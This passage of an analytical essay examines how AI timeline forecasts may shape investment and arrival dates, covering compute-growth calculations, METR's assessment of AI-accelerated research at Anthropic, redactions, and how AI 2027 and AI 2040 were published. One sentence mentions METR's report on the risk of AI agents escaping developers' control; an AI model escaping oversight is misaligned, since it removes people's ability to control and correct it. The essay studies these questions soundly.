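The date still looks too early. Most of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues used put a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and Greenblatt's definition of powerful AI is more demanding. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. Amodei has also changed his wording, writing in June 2026 that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued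 for "a year or two longer", which suggests mid-2027 to mid-2028. A reader of Greenblatt's post had guessed that the original date was a "slightly stale" company line that Anthropic would update or quietly drop.

If powerful AI arrives in 2028, Anthropic's forecast will have been about a year too early and a forecast of 2045 will have been seventeen years too late. Anthropic's forecast would fail a strict test of whether AI arrived by the predicted date, but it would have been far more useful than the 2045 forecast to a government deciding when to prepare.

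### Why can an interested forecaster be right?

Company heads may forecast accurately because they see unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered. Their interests may also follow from their beliefs, since people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to found AI companies. A steady bias does little harm once readers know its size, because they can add the usual delay.

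Leaders may also have good forecasting records because they influence the outcomes. A chief executive who predicts that AI will write most of the company's code, for example, can tell staff to use it. Scoring leaders separately on outcomes they cannot control, such as how quickly other industries adopt AI, would partly test this. If they were accurate only about their own companies, control would be the more likely explanation. Accurate forecasts about other industries could still reflect a feedback effect, because a widely believed forecast could raise spending across the economy.

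Superforecasters and many AI researchers expected slow progress, and progress sped up anyway. Their caution may have discouraged some investment, but the largest investors evidently listened to other forecasters or to their customers.

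## How far can extra money and people bring the date forward?

Even if a short timeline attracts much more investment, the date will barely change unless that money produces much more progress. A dispute about tariffs helps us estimate the effect. In April 2025 the writer Azeem Azhar calculated that President Trump's new tariffs could raise the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre by 15–17% or more, which might disrupt the schedule in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted the figure but replied that the computing power used for the largest model was growing about fourfold a year, so the tariffs might delay AGI by a few months at most.

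If the price of computing rises 15%, a company with a fixed budget gets 1/1.15 as much of it. At fourfold annual growth in computing, the company makes up the difference in log(1.15) ÷ log(4) = 0.10 years, or 1.2 months. A 17% price rise delays it by 1.4 months. The same formula works for extra spending, so a one-off doubling of spending brings every later level of computing forward by half a year.

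The feedback strength (how many years arrival moves for each year the forecast moves) also depends on how much a forecast changes spending, which nobody has measured. If, for illustration, a forecast three years shorter raised spending on computing by 50%, AGI would arrive 3.5 months sooner. That gives a feedback strength of about 0.1 and a multiplier of about 1.1, so a technical advance that would bring AGI 12 months closer on its own would bring it about 13 months closer. If the shorter forecast doubled spending, the feedback strength would be 0.17, and if it raised spending by only 10%, it would be 0.02.

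The fourfold figure is now slightly low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train leading language models is growing fivefold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold. The table repeats the calculation for both rates and for a slump in which growth falls to 1.5-fold.

| Annual growth in computing | Delay if costs rise 15–17% | Time gained from 50% more spending | Feedback strength | Time to reach 64 times today's computing |
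|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.0–1.2 months | 3.0 months | 0.08 | 2.6 years |
| 4-fold | 1.2–1.4 months | 3.5 months | 0.10 | 3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.8–2.1 months | 5.3 months | 0.15 | 4.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 4.1–4.6 months | 12 months | 0.33 | 10.3 years |

Extra money gains less time when growth is fast, because the company would soon have had that much computing anyway.

These estimates may be too high, since they assume that extra money buys chips at the old price. If half of the extra 50% only raised prices, companies would get 25% more computing and gain 1.9 months at fourfold annual growth. The calculation also ignores better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with fourfold growth in computing, that makes 14-fold growth a year, so 50% more computing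 would save only 1.8 months. But researchers find better algorithms partly through experiments, which also need computing. In the paper's model, extra computing eventually improves algorithms enough to restore the full 3.5 months. A feedback strength of 0.05 to 0.1 therefore seems reasonable if the 50% assumption is right.

### Keeping growth going

Losing investment could change the date much more than gaining it. If AGI needs 64 times today's computing power, and computing power grows fourfold each year, reaching AGI would take three years, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Doubling spending at the start would cut that to two and a half years. But if investors lost confidence and growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about ten years.

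Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a full recession might matter more than tariffs, but expected economic trouble to reduce computing by a roughly constant percentage. A reduction of that kind delays the date by a few months, while slower growth in computing lengthens the delay every year it continues.

Whitfill and colleagues studied a slowdown of this kind using OpenAI's projections, in which the company's computing grows more slowly from about 2028. In their model, halving the growth of computing also halves the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than it would on the simple trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

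The dates are probably too old to rely on, because they extend a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, and it has since grown faster. The model also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The results fitted it fairly well, though the researchers did not consider this decisive.

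Shared belief in a short timeline may therefore do more to sustain growth than to increase it. If investors sustained fourfold growth only when they expected AGI within a few years, their belief could make either a three-year or a ten-year forecast come true, as in the earlier all-or-nothing example.

This was a greater danger when AI companies depended on investors for nearly all their money. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August. Anthropic's share had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) reports that the company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Anthropic could probably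 keep paying for its present computing even if investors stopped believing in AGI. But to quadruple its spending every year, it would need either sales that grow equally fast or new money from people who expect that growth.

### What money cannot buy quickly

Chips are the clearest shortage. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand for them continued to outstrip supply, and new factories take years to build. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some signs point to a further slowdown, though this may only be a lull between generations of chips.

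A laboratory can expand its computing faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories still use less than half of the world's AI computing, but they may capture much more within a few years. After that, their computing could grow only about as fast as total chip production. Companies are already spending almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so speeding up production would require dramatic changes in the economy. If a forecast leads one laboratory to rent more computing, it may leave less for rivals, much as Meta's hiring from OpenAI moved researchers between companies without adding any.

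Power currently seems to be a less general limit. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use. Yet it found that the record size for an AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The best-funded builders have evidently found enough electricity so far, although a slow grid connection can still delay a particular site.

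Developers have also increased computing by training each model for longer, but this will soon stop helping. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that leading models will reach about nine months of training by around 2027. Runs longer than that are probably not worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms. Once training time stops growing, annual growth in training computing would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

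The hardest limit to assess is the time and computing that experiments need. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman called *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. If 10% of research cannot go any faster, research overall can go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. The scenario compresses about a century of human research into roughly a year, so a single bottleneck could make its schedule unachievable.

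Greenblatt replied that AI better than the best human researchers could by definition speed up everything those researchers do, leaving computing as the only serious possible bottleneck. He thought much better judgement about which experiments to run might make a fixed amount of computing over 100 times more useful, and guessed that a typical AI company employee gets a tenth as much out of it as the best one. His first argument is a good answer to the claim that some research tasks will always need people, but his argument about computing is weaker because nobody knows whether judgement can improve that far beyond the human range.

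Experienced researchers are scarce too, but adding more of them would speed up progress only modestly. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If companies recruited 10% more researchers of equal ability from other fields, software would improve about 5% faster. Over three years that would save less than two months, even if better software were the only source of progress. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the rate by 46%, but nobody could train that many in time.

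Current evidence suggests that chip production is the tightest limit on the AI industry as a whole. More money can increase production, but mostly after several years, so companies responding to a forecast of AGI in 2028 would not have time to build many of the factories that would help them meet that date.

### A model in which investment responds to AI

The calculations so far treat spending as something that investors decide and AI then follows. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, the influence runs both ways. The model has three modules:

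- The AI development module turns investment into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- The automation module works out what share of work tasks AI can do with that much effective compute, and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
- The macroeconomic module calculates how much the economy then produces and how much of this people consume or invest, including in AI.

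The main result is that investment and automation reinforce each other. Automation raises output, which makes further investment in AI more worthwhile and provides the money for it. This loop can accelerate growth, and it could run without any published forecasts.

In the basic version, a single planner makes every investment decision and knows in advance how much computing automation will require, so the planner could learn nothing new from a published timeline. In an optional version, investors are initially unsure how much computing is needed and revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to lower investment, for much the same reason that Pindyck's company waits before building its factory. A forecast could have an effect in this version by convincing investors that automation is closer than they thought.

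Users can change the assumptions that seem most likely to determine the answer, including how much effective compute full automation needs, how much the tasks AI cannot do slow down the rest, how much research spending improves chips and algorithms, and how steeply costs rise when everyone builds at once. The rise in costs affects the strength of the feedback most directly. One buyer can get more chips at a roughly constant price, about $30,000 for Nvidia's H100, but a worldwide rush strains the whole chip supply chain and makes each extra unit of computing much more expensive. If costs rise more steeply, a widely believed forecast can move the date less.

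GATE leaves out shortages of training data. It also assumes that one planner decides everything, so it cannot show what happens when rival companies all build early because they fear each other.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI can now bring the date forward more than a plausible increase in spending would. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

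METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

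That estimate depends on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The estimate also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate.

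METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. (The analysis of bottlenecks was among the evidence that Anthropic withheld.)

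Hiring could hardly have achieved the same result. Cotra reasons that for better software alone to double the pace of overall progress, software must improve two to three times as fast, because the growth of training computing is unchanged. If experiments need labour and computing in equal measure, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because more labour is needed as researchers use up the easier ideas. Ten times as many employees would not provide that much labour, since a team of ten does not get ten times as much valuable work done in an hour as one person.

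Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, a sensible company will also give them several times more computing to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training but apparently not in the computing used for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the resulting split as 44% for AI, 36% for experiment computing and 20% for everything else. It also mentions an Anthropic researcher whose work was limited by ideas and computing, and no longer by code.

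Tadepalli's split assumes that Anthropic could get more computing without the price rising, which is unlikely when chips are scarce. If the price rose steeply, Anthropic would have added less computing and AI would deserve more of the credit. The two accounts are also about slightly different questions. Anthropic may have added the computing only because AI had made it worth having, in which case neither AI nor the extra computing would have achieved much alone.

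Suppose three years of work remain at the old pace. Doubling the pace would save 18 months, three times as much as doubling spending saved in the earlier calculation. Even METR's lower figure, 1.3 times the old pace, would save about eight months. This assumes that faster progress on tests carries over to whatever AGI requires, and that other laboratories are speeding up too, neither of which METR established.

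AI-driven progress of this kind may depend less on investors becoming more confident. In GATE, better software makes every existing chip more useful, whereas better chips help only the companies that buy them. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* provides some evidence of this outside the model. It estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A laboratory whose AI finds better algorithms can therefore keep advancing for a while even if its investors become more cautious.

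However, it is doing so on computing that investors funded earlier because they believed in AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and its annualised revenue was still only $1 billion at the start of 2025, so investors must have paid for much of what it used before then. They may have been responding more to the models they had seen than to any published forecast date. But if they had waited for sales before investing, Anthropic would probably have had far fewer chips for developing the AI that now speeds up its research. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so the benefit of that early investment would not last long without new spending.

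Extra money might also have a larger effect if AIs do the research. In Greenblatt's model, doubling computing power without adding human researchers speeds up software progress by 37%. If AIs did all the research, doubling computing power would double both the number of AI researchers and the experiments they could run, so software would improve twice as fast. A forecast that attracted money for computing would then have a larger effect on the date, provided it came early enough for companies to build the data centres.

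## How should a forecast be published if it may change the outcome?

*AI 2027* advertised its authors' forecasting records and told a precise, smooth story. Soon after it came out, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, objected in a post that this made the near future look inevitable to readers new to the subject. Her objection applies to any vivid forecast. She wanted the scenario to explain what drives AI progress and what people could do to redirect it. In a later interview, Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she added that a friend in AI safety had found the scenario discouraging.

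Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. In a footnote, they said that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect. They said they were "emphatically" not doing this and hoped the events in their scenario would not happen.

There is no reason to doubt the authors' stated intentions, but a forecast's effect depends on how readers respond to it. A chief executive who concludes from the scenario that a rival may have superhuman AI in two years has the same reason to hurry with or without the footnote.

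According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but did not expect to have much influence. He said policy recommendations would come later, and would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than getting a few powerful people to pull strings. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence, and asked why the group had not waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together.

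### Who was right about AI 2027?

Huang was right about the scenario's reach. Millions of people read it, including Vice-President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview. Whether it changed what any of them did is much less certain, so Kokotajlo may still have been right that it would have little effect on events.

The recommendations took fifteen months. AI Futures Project published them in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this plan, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would force AI laboratories to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries. Even in this slower scenario, only 8% of Americans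 are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The group calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a policy by setting out in detail how it might work. The detail makes the plan easier to criticise. One reader of the group's announcement objected that the plan assumes politicians will see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and thought it neglected the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies.

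*AI 2040* answers Huang's question about what the authors wanted instead. But it came out fifteen months after *AI 2027*, when nearly half the time between that forecast's publication and the end of 2027 had passed. Holding back the forecast until the plan was ready would have been worse, since governments would have lost those months of warning. Publishing a short list of provisional recommendations with the forecast in April 2025 would have avoided most of the problem.

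Huang's interviewer suggested an even simpler approach, marking the turning points in the story and saying who could change each one. An obvious turning point in *AI 2027* is the committee vote that decides between its two endings. Huang found this bleak because it seemed to leave the future to a couple of swing voters, and this part of the objection holds up well. There is little evidence beyond her friend's reaction that the scenario makes readers feel powerless, though researchers could test this by giving some readers the story with a list of useful actions and others the story alone.

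Kokotajlo's preference for open discussion also looks sound. Critics could point out the scenario's weaknesses, including its title, because it was public. The authors eventually added a clarification to the front page in November 2025.

### Evidence that Anthropic would not publish

AI companies have an extra reason to worry about feedback, because rivals may learn from their evidence how to go faster as well as how soon AGI might arrive. Anthropic withheld most of METR's key evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's arrangement with METR let the company redact any non-public information.

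METR could still publish its main conclusions. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Readers therefore know that the gap is large. This matters because METR said much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and because the AI Futures Project relied on METR's estimate for its November dates.

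Outside assessments do not always lose this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that report was about the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control, which METR could probably discuss without revealing how to speed up research.

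Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a more troubling case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

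METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Publishing the figure of 1.97 would not have taught a rival how to do anything, so the fear of helping other developers is a poor reason to give readers a vaguer and more reassuring phrase instead.

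For most of the redacted evidence, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its profits. A method that speeds up research is valuable to Anthropic for the same reason it would help a competitor, so both motives favour keeping it secret. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in one sentence of a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December. In the letter, White refused the committee's request for the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

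Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied that day that this reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This request tests Anthropic's motives better, because members of parliament do not train AI models. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, but a second refusal would be harder to defend on safety grounds.

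The redactions also prevent only one kind of feedback. They hide Anthropic's methods, but rivals can still read that the company has roughly doubled its pace, and in Ding's model a sign like that can be enough to make them hurry.

### Two forecasts instead of one

A forecaster can reduce the problem by stating what the predicted date depends on. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change it. The researchers recommend asking how timelines would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

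Take the AI Futures Project's November forecast that a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027. Most people who hear the date will not hear that it assumed no deliberate slowdown. Here is the forecast rewritten as two conditional statements, with invented probabilities for illustration:

- If no government or leading company deliberately slows development, and spending on computing grows as planned, there is a 55% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and an 85% chance by the end of 2029.
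- If the United States and China have verified limits on AI development in force by April 2027, there is a 15% chance by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance by the end of 2029.

A legislator learns that the agreement would make a large difference but leave enough risk to justify preparing anyway. An investor can combine the two statements with a view of the politics. For example, an investor who puts the chance of the agreement at 20%, and otherwise expects no slowdown, should put the chance by the end of 2027 at 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 15% = 47%. A laboratory head who reads only the first statement has a reason to hurry, but the second describes a future in which rivals would have to slow down too.

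Conditional forecasts have drawbacks. Newspapers will probably print only the 55%, and nobody can ever check a forecast whose condition isn't met. The difference between two conditional forecasts also isn't necessarily the effect of the policy.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 without an agreement and 2031 with one. If it is slow, the dates are 2035 and 2039. The agreement delays AI by four years in either case. But governments are more likely to sign one if fast progress alarms them, so suppose the chance is 60% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. The average arrival date is then about 2032.1 with an agreement and 2032.5 without one. A reader comparing these averages would conclude that the agreement made AI arrive slightly earlier.

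To avoid this, a forecaster can estimate how far each action would move the date if the state of the technology were the same. The earlier estimates of the delay from tariffs and from a slump in investment are examples. Governments can use a list of such estimates to see where they have influence, but the list is equally useful to anyone who wants AGI sooner.

*AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing and in 2040 if they act. The authors chose the second date as a target for their plan. It is not an estimate of how long a real agreement would last, so the two dates are not a pair of conditional forecasts.

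### Publishing the whole spread

Even when a forecast states its conditions, the technology remains uncertain, and giving a single year hides that uncertainty. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses Kokotajlo's own AGI forecast from early 2026 as an example. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AGI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

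Ord thinks a policymaker would take "4 years" to mean three to five. Kokotajlo's probabilities would be more informative. He gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones. Ord also expects many people to consider the scenario a failed prediction at the end of 2027, because so many news outlets reported it as a precise forecast.

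Publishing the full range of possible dates with their probabilities also has drawbacks. It attracts less attention than a single date, and a minister may use it to justify picking whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares such a minister to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Uncertainty gives investors a reason to wait, so a wide range of dates could also discourage some of the investment that a confident date would encourage. If so, a forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive has a further reason to say so. Exaggerating the uncertainty to slow investment would still mislead everyone who relied on the forecast.

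### Should a forecaster also give advice, or keep quiet?

Climate scientists often publish projections together with the actions that would change them, and Huang's interviewer cited this as an example to follow. This gives readers a course of action, but it can make them suspect that the forecaster chose the date to support the advice. The AI Futures Project took that risk when it called for a slowdown in November. A group can reduce the suspicion by settling its forecast before it writes recommendations, publishing the model behind the forecast, and saying which recommendations it would keep if the date were ten years later.

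Forecasters could instead show their work only to officials. This might let a government prepare without alarming investors or rival companies, and it suits evidence that includes dangerous technical details. But outsiders could not correct mistakes, and anyone who saw a market-moving forecast early could profit from it. The officials who received it might also be the ones most likely to start a race. Kokotajlo's objection to relying on a few powerful people applies here too.

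METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a compromise in which an independent group sees the evidence and the public gets the conclusions. It works only if readers trust the group and the company does not control too much of what the group can say.

Silence prevents feedback only if other people keep quiet too. If a careful forecaster withdraws, company heads will go on announcing dates, and the average date the public hears will depend more on people with a commercial interest. Silence can also be informative, as Western physicists' silence on fission was to Flyorov. The case for withholding a forecast is strongest when the forecast rests on new evidence that would speed up a rival and that nobody could use to make AI safer. A date based on public trends rarely meets that description.

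### Plans that work for many dates

People who use forecasts can also reduce the feedback by choosing plans that do not depend on a particular year. If a government would do the same thing whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2045, a revised forecast will not change its behaviour. Sarma and colleagues recommend several investments of this kind, including government staff with technical expertise, the capacity to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination.

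They would match other policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests before companies release it. Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs before helping workers, but they need to prepare the insurance and retraining programmes years in advance. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest events that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They warn against making the response automatic, since AI has passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. The best evidence that the second event has happened is also inside the AI companies, and if they redact it, a government may not find out until much later.

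Ord recommends a portfolio of work and says governments should give extra weight to early arrival, because they will be least prepared for it. But Ord worries that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on short timelines instead of insuring against them. Founding a research field or writing a book can take five years or more to have much effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at only about one in five, so there is roughly a four in five chance that a book would come out in time to matter.

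Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further and argues that more precise dates rarely change what people should do. This is persuasive for her own cause, because someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe will want the same law whether it would otherwise arrive in 2028 or 2035. Her argument is also a good reason to pay less attention to forecasters' small revisions.

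But many other decisions do depend on the date, including whether to build a data centre or start a doctorate. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 probabilities, a project that would produce results in January 2033 had a 37% chance of doing so before AGI arrived. A forecast of earlier or later AGI could reasonably change whether someone started it.

The case for strict safety rules also depends on when AGI will arrive. Delaying them could be disastrous if AGI is close, but if it is decades away, Sarma and colleagues point out, rules written now may burden small companies, hinder open-source developers and leave power with a few large laboratories.

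The date transformative AI arrives may even determine whether some policies help or do harm. American export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord says the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the controls may have slowed China when it mattered most, but by 2035 China will have had thirteen years to catch up and may be ahead.
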